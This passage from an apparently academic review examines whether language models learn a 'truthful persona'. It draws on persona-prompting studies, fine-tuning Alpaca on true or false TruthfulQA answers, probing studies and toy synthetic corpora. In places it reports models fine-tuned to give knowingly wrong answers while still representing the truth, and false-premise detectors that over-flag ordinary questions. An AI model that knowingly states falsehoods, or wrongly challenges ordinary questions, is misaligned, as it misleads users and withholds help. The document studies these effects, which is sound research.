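It later became common advice to tell a chatbot that it is an expert. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested this advice on instruction-tuned models from four families, using 162 roles, from "mother" to "software engineer". The models answered 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to natural science. No role did significantly better than using no role, and some did worse. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than other roles.

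Zheng's group also found that picking the best role for each question would raise accuracy considerably. Part of this gain must be luck, because with 162 attempts at a multiple-choice question, some role will often hit on the right answer. The group's methods for choosing the role in advance often did no better than choosing at random.

Models respond to the roles they are given. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, found that in all seven models they tested, answers varied more across 162 personas than across 30 ways of saying "a helpful assistant". Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, assigned five open models occupations such as nurse, pilot and economist, and the models usually kept to them across surveys, essays and conversations. So if naming an expert does not improve accuracy, it is probably not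 because models ignore the instruction.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of accuracy. The researchers ran nine instruction-tuned models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. For TruthfulQA, one of the tasks, the matching persona was an expert in fact-checking, and the mismatched ones included experts in chess and marine biology. Some expert personas were fixed for a whole task, while another model wrote the others to fit each question at three levels of specialisation, such as history, ancient history and Minoan civilisation.

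The expert persona helped or made no significant difference on 78 to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Across all models, the fixed experts produced no significant gain, but the more specialised experts written for each question did. The relevance of the expertise mattered very little. Moving from an unrelated field to a related one, or from a related field to the right one, added 0.2 percentage points on average. The harm from irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, was larger than the benefit from expertise. These details lowered accuracy on many tasks, by almost 30 points in the worst case.

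*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found that expert personas lowered overall accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly gave 35/36 as the probability that two dice total at least 3, but after a prompt that gave it the persona of a mathematics expert, it counted nine outcomes below 3 instead of one. The personas helped with other tasks, such as extracting information from a text. A "safety monitor" persona raised the rate at which models refused harmful requests on one test from 53.2% to 70.9%.

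In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to longer answers and newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They took tasks from real conversations in which a user had assigned the model a role, and tested each one with and without the role. A language model graded most aspects of the replies against checklists. In most of the eight models, the role made replies read more like expert work, with more attention to trade-offs and special cases. The score for expert depth rose by up to 20 points on a scale of 0 to 100, but stayed flat in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

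The effect on correctness was unclear. By the main grader's scores, domain correctness rose in seven models and fell in one, but the direction of the effect changed when models from other companies did the grading. Replies in a role also contained slightly more unsupported specifics in six of the eight models. This increase disappeared once Ji's group adjusted for length, so the likely cause is that replies in a role are longer. When the group sorted 321 such failures from one model, the most common were statistics and named people or institutions. They did not check whether the specifics were false.

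This result matters for the hypothesis because reliable sources might share features such as detail and technical vocabulary. Assigning a role can evidently produce these features without a matching gain in accuracy. If a truthful persona exists, sounding like an expert is not enough to select it.

### What it means when a named expert adds nothing

On the simplest reading, the hypothesis predicts that naming an expert in the prompt will make answers more accurate, because experts belong to the truthful cluster. Studies since 2023 mostly contradict this prediction, but there are several ways the hypothesis could still be true.

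Most of these tests measure knowledge rather than whether a model repeats myths, and a persona can't supply missing knowledge or do a calculation. A failure to improve on MMLU is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis. TruthfulQA is a much better test, but it was only one of the 27 tasks in *Principled Personas*, and Zheng's group took all its questions from MMLU.

The phrase "You are an expert" may also be poor evidence about the source. Its value as evidence depends on how much more often it comes before reliable text than before unreliable text, and articles by real experts seldom begin with it. A byline, a journal's name or a run of accurate statements might be far more informative. This defence is plausible, but it would be more convincing if someone had specified beforehand which cues should work.

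A third possibility is that post-training has already selected a truthful persona. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training teaches a model to play a particular character, the Assistant, and developers reward that character for accuracy. If so, naming a reliable speaker in the prompt should make little difference, but naming an unreliable one should make the model less accurate. In the invented example from the previous section, suppose post-training has raised the weight on the truthful persona to 95%, which gives the true answer a probability of about 87%. Naming an expert can add at most about three points, because the maximum is 90%, while a cue as strong as one false statement would lower the probability to about 69%.

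Some evidence supports this asymmetry. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that the largest Llama and Gemma models often became less accurate as the persona's stated education fell. Averaged over all nine models, though, each additional level of education raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. The models may also simply have learned to act out the role during post-training.

Two findings fit the Assistant explanation badly. First, Alpaca was already an instruction-following assistant, but GPT-judge rated only 39% of its answers truthful, so post-training does not always select a truthful persona. Second, a truthful persona already in place would explain why prompting the model to be an expert adds nothing, but not why accuracy fell by several points in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. They found larger losses on MMLU in models trained more heavily to follow system prompts, the standing instructions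 that come before a conversation. They suggest that a persona prompt shifts a model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts. Another explanation is that the prompt replaces the Assistant with a fictional expert who is less accurate. That might also explain why giving a model a name can reduce accuracy, but so would ordinary sensitivity to irrelevant words.

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version would help decide between these explanations. If expert personas add nothing because of the Assistant persona, naming a reliable source should help the base model on questions about popular myths but make little difference after post-training. The comparison would need to count only answers that are both true and informative, since GPT-3's apparent gain in 2021 came mostly from answers that avoided the question. If naming reliable sources did not help the base model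 either, even with cues that actually accompany accurate text, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, which holds that the truthful persona forms during pretraining.

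## What fine-tuning on true or false answers does to unrelated answers

The main evidence in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* comes from fine-tuning, not from prompts. Joshi and colleagues found that training Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions made it give more true answers to questions about unrelated facts. Training it on false answers had the opposite effect.

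### The experiment

The researchers split TruthfulQA at random, using 80% of the questions (about 650) for training and the other 164 for testing. They trained Alpaca to give true answers to the training questions in truthful fine-tuning and false answers in untruthful fine-tuning. Each run went through the training questions 30 times.

To save computing power, Joshi's group used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to some of them. Instead of multiplying by a weight matrix W, the model multiplies by W + BA, where B is only 16 numbers wide and A is only 16 high. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain 131,072. The group corrected only the matrices that determine how much each token draws on each earlier token, not those that determine what information passes between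 them.

Fine-tuning on any set of questions might make a model better at answering questions. To check this, the researchers also fine-tuned Alpaca on equally large samples from TriviaQA and from MS MARCO, a collection of search-engine queries with answers. They reasoned that these questions seldom have a popular false answer, so training on them should make Alpaca better at answering questions without affecting which persona it adopts.

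The researchers also wanted a test that did not come from TruthfulQA, so they used a set of statements about common misconceptions from BigBench, a large collection of tests for language models. They had GPT-3.5 turn the statements into questions, corrected some by hand, and removed any on topics that TruthfulQA covers, which left 83 questions. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

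| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, GPT-judge | TruthfulQA, graded by hand | BigBench, graded by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| TruthfulQA, true answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| TruthfulQA, false answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

The 95% margins of error are 4 to 8 percentage points on TruthfulQA and 10 or 11 on BigBench.

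Human graders judged that Alpaca answered 52 of the 164 TruthfulQA test questions truthfully before fine-tuning, 95 after truthful fine-tuning and 11 after untruthful fine-tuning. Truthful fine-tuning therefore improved the score by 26 percentage points by the human grades, compared with 35 by GPT-judge's. GPT-judge marked more answers truthful than the human graders did for every version of Alpaca, especially the versions trained on true TruthfulQA answers and on MS MARCO, so the human grades are the safer measure. The changes in both directions are far too large to be chance even by the human grades.

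In a harder version of the test, Joshi's group left whole categories of questions out of the training data. They left out three groups in turn: 104 questions that TruthfulQA files under misconceptions, 283 on specialised subjects such as law, health and economics, and 104 on stereotypes, conspiracies, superstitions and similar topics. Each time, Alpaca became more truthful on the missing group, and nearly as truthful as when it had trained on every category.

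Fine-tuning also needed few examples. Training on 20% of TruthfulQA, or about 160 questions, worked as well as training on 80%, and training on 5% still produced a substantial improvement. Putting 20 questions with true answers in the prompt, without fine-tuning, also produced a substantial improvement, but 10 were not enough.

### From unrelated facts to a shared cause

The training data includes the fact that blood type has no influence on personality, and the test data includes the fact that a single day's weather does not reflect the climate. The second fact can't be inferred from the first. If Alpaca gets the second right only after training on the first, it presumably had the information already, and the training made it more likely to use it. Dozens of answers on unrelated subjects changed in this way, so they probably depend on something in common, which Joshi and colleagues think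 is the persona.

A result from Li and colleagues supports the first part of this argument. They raised Alpaca's score on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1% by steering it, without any fine-tuning. They used the same steering vectors for every question, so these can't have supplied hundreds of separate answers. Alpaca must have been able to produce many more true answers than it normally gave.

The inference from a shared cause to a truthful persona is much weaker, because a habit of answering in a particular way would also affect every topic at once, and a model could learn one from a few dozen examples. Joshi and colleagues nonetheless write that the generalisation "is only possible if" language models have learned a persona representation that controls truthfulness. A habit would carry over to the missing categories too, because the same three researchers wrote all of TruthfulQA's questions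 for the same purpose, and the training data would keep the style of the test even without the questions on law.

The control experiments are supposed to exclude explanations of this kind, and they do show that practice at answering questions is not enough to explain the rise in truthfulness. But in one of them, fine-tuning Alpaca on correct answers from TriviaQA reduced its true answers from 52 to 25. The researchers had expected no such change. A likely reason is that trivia answers are brief and accept the question's premise. A model that has picked up this habit will be more likely to name a consequence of smashing a mirror than to say that there is none. If the form of the training answers can lower truthfulness by 16 points, it could also account for a good part of the 26-point rise.

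### A much weaker result on BigBench

On the 83 BigBench questions, truthful fine-tuning raised the share of true answers by only five percentage points, or about four questions. A rough 95% interval for the change runs from a 10-point fall to a 20-point rise. Untruthful fine-tuning lowered the share by more than 23 points, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance. So there is good evidence that the effect of training on false answers carries over to a different test, but little evidence that the effect of training on true answers does.

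Some asymmetry is to be expected, because a question usually has many wrong answers and few right ones. Even after learning to answer truthfully, a model has to know the right answer, whereas it can make up a false one. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, makes a similar distinction between a model's background knowledge and its "truthful orientation", both of which affect its score. Fine-tuning might have given Alpaca the orientation without adding any knowledge. It reached 58% on one test and 59% on the other, so perhaps that is about as high as its knowledge allows. It started at 54% on BigBench, much closer to that level than on the other test.

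If this is right, the small gain on BigBench does not count against the persona hypothesis. Researchers could check by first testing which of the 83 facts Alpaca has learned, for instance by asking about each in several ways, and then counting only the questions about those facts.

The sizes of these effects also depend on the baseline. Both control runs lowered Alpaca's BigBench score, to 45% and 49%, so perhaps any fine-tuning on short answers lowers it somewhat. Compared with the average of the controls, truthful fine-tuning raised the score by 12 points and untruthful fine-tuning lowered it by 17, so the two effects are much closer in size than when measured against Alpaca before fine-tuning. But the controls may be a poor baseline if they trained Alpaca to take questions at face value, and with so few questions, even a 12-point difference could be due to chance.

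A less favourable explanation is that truthful fine-tuning mostly taught Alpaca something about TruthfulQA that was of little use elsewhere. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern with steering vectors they had derived from TruthfulQA answers. The vectors doubled Alpaca's score on TruthfulQA, but the improvement on three other benchmarks was smaller.

The effect of fine-tuning on false answers could have carried over to unrelated questions for an equally shallow reason. The false answers in TruthfulQA mostly agree with what the question suggests. A model that learned to agree with every suggestion would repeat misconceptions on any test about misconceptions, whether or not it represented them as false.

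### What the model may have learned instead

The simplest possibility, which Joshi and colleagues raise in a footnote, is that some of Alpaca's improvement came from saying "no" more often. Namjoo and colleagues found that 25% of the true answers in the two-option version of TruthfulQA open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

Training on TruthfulQA does teach such cues to some models. Namjoo and colleagues trained nine simple classifiers to tell its true answers from its false ones, each using the internal representations of a different language model. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new questions about misconceptions, using a language model to reverse the cues so that the false answers began with a negation, included hedges and were longer, while the true ones were bare assertions. Five of the nine classifiers picked the true answer less than half the time, and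 the one using Llama-3.2-3B did so only 27% of the time. Training that classifier on their cleaned subset of TruthfulQA instead raised its accuracy to 45%.

On 131 ordinary factual questions, where the answers had no such reversal, the classifiers trained on the full test scored between 53% and 68%. They had evidently learned a good deal about how true TruthfulQA answers look, but only a little about truth. Alpaca learned from the same kind of answers, so it may have learned the same cues, but this result doesn't show that it did, because judging a finished answer is a different task from writing one.

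Another well-known criticism of TruthfulQA concerns its multiple-choice version, so it does not apply to Alpaca, which had to write its own answers. In 2025 Alex Turner and a colleague showed that simple test-taking rules do well on the original multiple-choice version, such as picking the odd one out or rejecting options that paraphrase each other. Namjoo and colleagues report that even a small classifier that never saw the questions could come close to the best models this way. The benchmark's creators responded with the two-option version. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that nearly all models did better with two options than with the longer lists, so the models had probably not been relying on such rules.

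Alpaca may also have learned to say very little, which accounts for most of GPT-3's gain from the "helpful" prompt. *TruthFlow* (2025), a paper on another method of making models more truthful, points out that some of the best answers listed in TruthfulQA are "I have no comment", so fine-tuning on the listed answers could teach a model to evade questions. Joshi's group reports no scores for informativeness, so we can't tell how much of Alpaca's improvement came from informative answers. Evasion probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because a model that had become generally evasive should have done much better on BigBench too.

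### Suspecting a trick question

Another possibility is that Alpaca learned to reject whatever a question seems to assume. Almost every question in TruthfulQA invites a false answer, so fine-tuning only on such questions could teach a model this habit. The habit would apply to any topic and would look like truthfulness on a test made of trick questions.

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, trained models to do something very close to this. They collected 2,365 questions with false premises, such as "How many eyes does the sun have?", and paired each with a minimally edited version whose premise was true. Large models often accepted a false premise even when they could correctly answer a direct question about it. GPT-3, for example, replied that tiger eggs are larger than chicken eggs, but answered no when asked whether tigers lay eggs.

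Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned MACAW-11B, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, to classify each question as tricky or not before answering it. Before this training, the model flagged about 9% of the false premises. After training on 256 pairs of questions, it flagged 81%, but it also flagged 24% of ordinary science questions, up from none. When they mixed some ordinary questions into the training, that figure fell to about 2%, and the model still flagged 72% of the false premises.

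As in the Alpaca experiment, the model already had much of the knowledge it needed, a few hundred examples were enough to make it use that knowledge, and the effect extended to questions on other topics. The model usually told the two versions of a question apart rather than treating every question as suspect, but it became too suspicious when the training data contained no ordinary questions. The truthful fine-tuning of Alpaca also used no ordinary questions, and Joshi's group did not test whether the fine-tuned model wrongly corrected people.

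The same trade-off appears in much newer models. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared methods for making models notice false presuppositions. Most of the methods use prompts instead of fine-tuning. In almost every setting, the methods that caught more false presuppositions also did worse on normal questions. Without sources to consult, Gemini-3-Flash rejected 93% of the false presuppositions in questions about cancer, but accepted only 33% of the true ones. Wang and colleagues also sampled 100 real questions to chatbots and found false presuppositions in about 13. With that mix, simply asking the model the question gave the best results overall. A model could therefore score higher on TruthfulQA but give worse answers in ordinary use.

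A habit of debunking may be compatible with the persona hypothesis. Fact-checkers and sceptical science writers are sources too, and their texts all reject popular claims. If Alpaca learned during pretraining that such texts are usually right, and fine-tuning made it write like them, then it selected a truthful persona in the broad sense that Joshi and colleagues allow. But this persona is much narrower than the one they describe, which is supposed to include the BBC and the CDC. A debunker would be unreliable on ordinary questions and on true claims that sound like myths.

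Training a model on false answers that sound like debunking, such as "No, vaccines have never prevented any disease," could separate the effect of truth from the effect of a debunking style. If the model still became more truthful on TruthfulQA, the improvement would have to come from the style.

### Newer models and other data

In the full experiment, researchers fine-tune a model on true or false answers and then count its true answers to unrelated questions. No one appears to have published a replication on a newer model, but several studies have covered parts of the experiment.

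The study closest in design is Zolfaghari's (2026) *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. Zolfaghari used LoRA to fine-tune two versions of each of five open models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on true TruthfulQA answers and one on false ones. Zolfaghari compared the versions' activations, but not how truthfully they answer new questions. Linear probes separated the two versions' activations almost perfectly, and probes fitted on TruthfulQA also separated them on MMLU questions, with an AUROC of at least 0.91.

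Zolfaghari's own checks count against interpreting this as a general representation of honesty. Probes could also distinguish two versions of a model trained on different random data, with an AUROC of about 0.99 or higher, so LoRA leaves a recognisable trace whatever the training data contain. This trace pointed in a largely different direction from the one that separated true from false training, so it doesn't fully explain the result. More damagingly, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, barely above chance, when the questions were reworded. A probe that had found a persona should not depend so heavily on wording.

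Training on other data can also raise scores on TruthfulQA. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to make the better one more likely, and favours factual answers. This raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions from 50.0% to 58.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on factually correct answers, which is closer to what Joshi's group did, gave the best scores for written answers but only 39.3% on the multiple-choice questions. So the apparent benefit of training on true answers may depend on how researchers measure it. Learning which of two answers is false may also be more useful than seeing only true ones.

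Traits other than truthfulness can also spread from one subject to another. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) studies models fine-tuned to show a behavioural trait in one domain and measures how often the trait appears in others. Across several model families, the trait's rates inside and outside the training domain often have a linear relationship after a standard transformation of the percentages. If traits in general tend to spread in this regular way, the spread of truthfulness is weaker evidence about how pretraining organised true and false text.

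For untruthful fine-tuning, the nearest modern equivalent is by Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*. They had models write wrong answers to questions on mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, and sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. At the mildest level, the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid. At the most extreme, it is floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers then used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3.6-27B on one level in one subject at a time. On new questions in the same subject, the model gave answers about as wrong as the ones it had trained on. (Such training can also cause misbehaviour that has nothing to do with facts.)

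When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model a choice of answers, it still assigned a higher probability to the true one. This fits the view that fine-tuning on false answers changes which answers a model gives without erasing its knowledge. However, a linear probe for truth was worse at distinguishing true answers from false ones after fine-tuning, so the evidence is not entirely consistent.

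The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that untruthful fine-tuning selects a cluster of unreliable sources. Hardly anyone writes that the Eiffel Tower is in the Gulf of Mexico, so the model can't have been imitating people who believe it. To be wrong by a consistent amount, the model probably has to use the right answer in some way. The web contains jokers and liars, who know the truth and say something else, and the model may have drawn on them. But they are a different persona from the InfoWars writer, who may sincerely believe that vaccines cause cancer, and Alpaca's false answers could have come from either.

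## Synthetic corpora in which the authors' truthfulness is controlled

Fine-tuning experiments start from a pretrained model, so they cannot show why Alpaca has true answers it doesn't use. The cause may be clusters of reliable sources on the web or some other property of web text, and finding out would require removing the clusters from the training data and training the model again. The second part of the persona hypothesis claims that a model can infer a truthful persona only if truthful sources have something in common. Testing this requires two corpora that differ in that respect and little else. Researchers therefore invent small worlds, decide who writes what about them, and train small networks from scratch on the resulting text. This gives them control over the data, but the text lacks most of what makes real text difficult.

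### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

The simplest of these worlds is Andreas's toy encyclopedia, in which A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both, even where the two sets contradict each other. The three types are equally common, and each unlabelled article lists ten propositions that its author believes. Andreas trained an LSTM on these articles. An LSTM is an older kind of neural network that reads a text one item at a time and carries forward a running summary, called the hidden state.

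Halfway through an article, a linear probe could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy, which is close to the best possible. If the two sets are equally large and share no propositions, an O-type author's first five propositions will all come from the same set one time in 16, and the article will look like an A-type or B-type author's. O-type authors write a third of the articles, so even a perfect reader would misclassify one article in 48, for an accuracy of 98%. The network seems to have learned nearly everything about the author that can be inferred from the text.

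The hidden state also affects what the network writes. Without any intervention, 31% of its articles fitted an A-type author and 33% a B-type author, while only an O-type author could have written the other 36%. When the network started from the average hidden state for A-type articles, the A-type share rose to 89%, and the rest were O-type.

So a network can infer an unlabelled source and use that inference. This does not involve truth, however, because neither set of beliefs is the correct one. The network also never has to predict an author's beliefs about a new subject.

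### Arithmetic with true and false meanings

The arithmetic experiment in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* adds both of these elements. Joshi's group invented operators, which are symbols like + that take two numbers and return a third. Each operator has two meanings, and the researchers chose one of them at random to count as true. Every line of the corpus comes from this procedure:

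a ~ U(S),  op ~ U(O),  x, y ~ U({1, 2, …, n})

z = opᵀ(x, y) with probability p(a, op), and z = opᶠ(x, y) otherwise

The procedure picks an agent a from the set S, an operator op from the set O, and two numbers up to n, all uniformly at random (written U). The limit n is 100 or 200, depending on the test. The agent then uses the operator's true meaning, opᵀ, with probability p(a, op), and its false meaning, opᶠ, otherwise. This probability is above 0.8 where the agent is truthful and below 0.2 where it is untruthful.

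One operator's true meaning, for example, is to add the first digit of x + 4 to the first digit of 2y. Its false meaning is to add the last digit of 2y to the first two digits of x. If x is 23 and y is 57, the true answer is 2 + 1 = 3 and the false answer is 4 + 23 = 27. A truthful agent called G would usually produce this line:

`G | 23 op1 57 = 3`

The researchers trained a transformer with only four layers to predict such lines. Each line included the identity of the agent writing it, but not whether the answer was true.

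Since the researchers picked the true meanings at random, true answers have no special property. In a corpus with two truthful agents and two untruthful ones, swapping the labels "true" and "false" would change nothing that a model could detect. The model can learn at most that the two groups of agents calculate differently. This is compatible with the persona hypothesis, which requires truthful sources to resemble one another but doesn't require truth to be special. However, the same process would work equally well for a group of sources that shared consistent errors.

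### A probe that may only read the agent's name

Joshi's group first tested whether a linear probe could predict if the model's answer would be true. They made two kinds of corpus, each with four agents and 8, 12, 16 or 20 operators. In the clustered corpus, agents A and B were truthful and agents C and D were untruthful on every operator. In the unclustered corpus, each agent was truthful on its own set of operators, and the sets did not overlap.

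Joshi and colleagues fitted the probes to activations at the equals sign, using half of the operators, and tested them on the other half. The probes had higher F1 scores on the clustered corpus than on the unclustered one, regardless of the number of operators. Scores on the unclustered corpus also varied more depending on which operators were used for fitting. They conclude that true and false statements can be distinguished only if the agents form clusters.

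The test does not establish this, because a probe could succeed on the clustered corpus by identifying the agent. Each line starts with the agent's name, and in that corpus the name is enough to predict whether an answer is likely to be true. The researchers fitted the probe on labelled answers from all four agents, so it could have learned to group A with B even if the model represented the four agents as unrelated. In the unclustered corpus, an agent's name does not reliably predict whether its answers on a new operator are true, so the scores would differ between the corpora even if the model had not connected the truthful agents. Fitting the probe on A and C and testing it on B and D would show whether the model had connected them.

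The scores also have different baselines, because F1 depends on how common each label is. Agents are truthful on half of the agent-operator pairs in the clustered corpus, but on at most a quarter in the unclustered one.

### Predicting an agent's answers on a new operator

The other test is more convincing because it is based on the model's own answers. In the training data, agents A, B and C use all four operators, but D, E, F and G use only the first three. The researchers then measured the probability the model assigned to true and false answers when D, E, F and G used the fourth. They ran the test ten times, choosing the operators' definitions at random.

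The two corpora differ only in how A, B and C behave. In the table, T means that an agent is truthful on an operator, and U means that it is untruthful.

| Corpus | Agent | Operator 1 | Operator 2 | Operator 3 | Operator 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered | A | T | T | T | T |
| Clustered | B | T | T | T | T |
| Clustered | C | U | U | U | U |
| Unclustered | A | T | T | U | U |
| Unclustered | B | U | U | T | T |
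| Unclustered | C | U | T | U | T |
| Both | D | U | U | U | ? |
| Both | E | U | U | T | ? |
| Both | F | U | T | T | ? |
| Both | G | T | T | T | ? |

In the clustered corpus, the model predicted that G would be truthful on the fourth operator and D untruthful. The probability it assigned to a true answer rose from D to G, in line with how truthful each agent had been on the other three operators.

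In the unclustered corpus, the model predicted that G would be untruthful on the fourth operator, although G had been truthful in every example the model had seen from it. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to G's similarity to A. G agrees with A on two of the first three operators, and with B and C on only one each. A is untruthful on the fourth operator, so the model predicts the same of G.

This result is strong evidence against the idea that the model merely gives the most common answer. In both corpora, two of the three agents in the training data for the fourth operator were truthful, so about 63% of the answers were true. A model that followed frequency would have treated G the same way in both corpora and given D the true answer in both.

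The prediction for D in the clustered corpus is close to what the hypothesis requires a model to do with popular myths. The model predicted that D would give the less common answer because D resembled C. That answer was false only because the researchers had labelled it so. If they had swapped the labels, D would have been a reliable source, and the model would have predicted D's true but less common answer from how D had behaved on other subjects.

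### A persona or a half-filled table

The agents and operators form a table with four empty cells, which the model fills in by using similar rows. Inferring a persona might be no more than filling in cells this way, much as recommendation systems predict a viewer's rating of a film from the ratings of people with the same tastes.

A simple calculation shows how much table completion can achieve. It codes truthful as 1 and untruthful as −1, finds the weighted combination of the rows for A, B and C that is closest to a new agent's first three entries, and then applies the same weights to their entries for the fourth operator.

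| Prediction for operator 4 | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered corpus | −1 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Unclustered corpus | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The method reproduces the steady rise in the clustered corpus and the surprising result for G in the unclustered one, without assigning any agent to a persona. It does less well on the other agents in the unclustered corpus. Like the nearest-neighbour explanation, it predicts that D, E and F will all be truthful, whereas Joshi and colleagues report no consistent trend.

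Small transformers may be good at this sort of problem. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) points out that an addition table is a matrix of rank 2, so combining two simple patterns generates every entry. A small transformer began to succeed at addition with about 1,500 examples. A standard algorithm for matrix completion, which fills in a matrix's missing entries, began to succeed at about the same point. The paper adds that transformers can do things that matrix completion can't.

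A persona can be seen as one kind of pattern for completing a table. If agents fall into groups, a model can assign a new agent to a group and predict that it will behave like the others. But the model in the arithmetic experiments didn't need groups to generalise. In the clustered corpus, C was the only untruthful agent it saw use the fourth operator, and that was enough for it to extend C's behaviour to D. In the unclustered corpus there was no truthful group, yet the model still extended A's behaviour to G. Clustering determined whether the model treated agents who had been truthful on other operators as truthful on the new one.

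The two ideas make different predictions when a writer is new. *Deep Models of Interactions Across Sets* (2018) explains that standard methods for completing tables learn a separate description of each row and column, so they can make predictions only about rows and columns that appeared in training. The arithmetic model was in a similar position because it had already learned something about each agent's name from three operators. But a language model often has to continue a text by someone whose name it has never seen.

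An experiment that combined the two toy worlds could test this. Each document would contain several equations by one unnamed agent, as in Andreas's encyclopedia. After training, the model would see a document in which a new agent answers truthfully on three operators, and would have to answer on a fourth. To answer truthfully, it would have to infer from the text what sort of agent was writing, as the persona hypothesis proposes, because it would have no stored row for that agent.

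### Computing both answers

Joshi and colleagues also looked for evidence of how the arithmetic model trained on the clustered corpus might select an answer. It could infer the persona first and calculate only the answer that persona would give, or calculate both answers and then choose. They fitted probes to the model's last layer to predict the first digit at which the true and false answers differ. If the answers were 23 and 26, for example, one probe would be trained to predict the 3 and the other the 6. As a control, they fitted probes to predict answers for unrelated operators.

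| Answer | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 93% | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Control for the true answer | 48% | 45% | 45% | 46% |
| False | 96% | 95% | 91% | 79% |
| Control for the false answer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 24% |

These are the probes' accuracies on new equations with the fourth operator. Even for D, an untruthful agent, the activations usually contained the true answer, and for G they usually contained the false one. The researchers infer that the model calculates both answers and outputs the one that fits the persona.

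If large language models work the same way, fine-tuning on true answers would only have to change which answer the model chooses. That might explain why about 160 questions were enough to make Alpaca more truthful on subjects that the training data did not cover. But the arithmetic model had to handle only two possible meanings for each operator and saw many examples of both. A language model may have many possible answers to a question, some of which it has rarely seen, and representing all of them at once would be much harder. The probes also show only that a linear classifier can extract both answers, not that the model uses them.

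### What changes when text carries the name of its source

Joshi and colleagues list the agents' names as a limitation of their experiment, since a real model usually has to infer the source from the text. Names make this easier, but they may also affect how well a model learns to do it. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that training with labels can leave a model worse at inferring the source when the labels are missing.

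The researchers generated sentences from artificial grammars. Five hidden choices, each between two sets of rules, determined a sentence's grammar, so there were 32 possible grammars. A model trained without labels had to infer these choices from the sentence. For other models, the researchers began half of the training sentences with labels that revealed one, three or all five of the choices. They then gave every model the start of a sentence without labels and counted how often the completed sentence was grammatical.

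| Choices revealed in training | After 5 tokens | After 10 tokens | After 25 tokens | After 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Given only five tokens, the models that had seen three or five labels almost always failed. Linear probes on these models' activations recovered the hidden choices about as well as random guessing, which likely explains the failures. With 50 or 100 tokens, the difference between models in what the probes could recover largely disappeared. All the models had nearly the same average loss on unlabelled text, so the usual measure of a language model's quality would not have revealed the problem.

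Every line in the arithmetic corpus names its agent, and a single equation gives little other evidence of who wrote it, so the model had no reason to learn to infer agents from what they write. Its results therefore show only what a model can do once it knows the source. Experiments like Andreas's test whether a model can infer the source. Ravfogel and colleagues use no sources and rely on the tendency of true statements to appear together.

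### When errors are harder to learn than the truth

Joshi and colleagues also made the true and false meanings about equally complicated, so that their model would learn both at a similar pace. They leave open whether truth is easier to learn than falsehood in real text. If it is, a model could favour true statements even when its training data contained no truthful persona.

Krestnikov's mathematics corpora isolate this possibility because their solutions have no authors. As described earlier, in the largest of the original models truth had a modest advantage over random errors, but usually none over a single consistent false rule. In the arithmetic experiment, both meanings of each operator are consistent rules, so truth probably had no such advantage. This makes it more likely that that experiment's results depended on which agents resembled one another.

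Comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one can overstate the advantage. The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a higher probability in 87% of such comparisons. But suppose a problem has ten possible wrong answers, and a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05. The model is only matching frequencies, yet the right answer will have the higher probability in every comparison. Krestnikov's figure of 59% for the 86-million-parameter model avoids this problem because it counts all the possible wrong solutions together.

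The original argument that models favour whatever is easier to compress rested on the same mistake. In one experiment, Krestnikov replaced a single false rule with two and chose between them at random for each problem, which should have made the false solutions harder to compress. The correct solution's share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, but the score from pairwise comparisons rose from 47% to 79% because the false answers were now split between two rules. This increase looked like a preference for truth and strong support for the compression argument.

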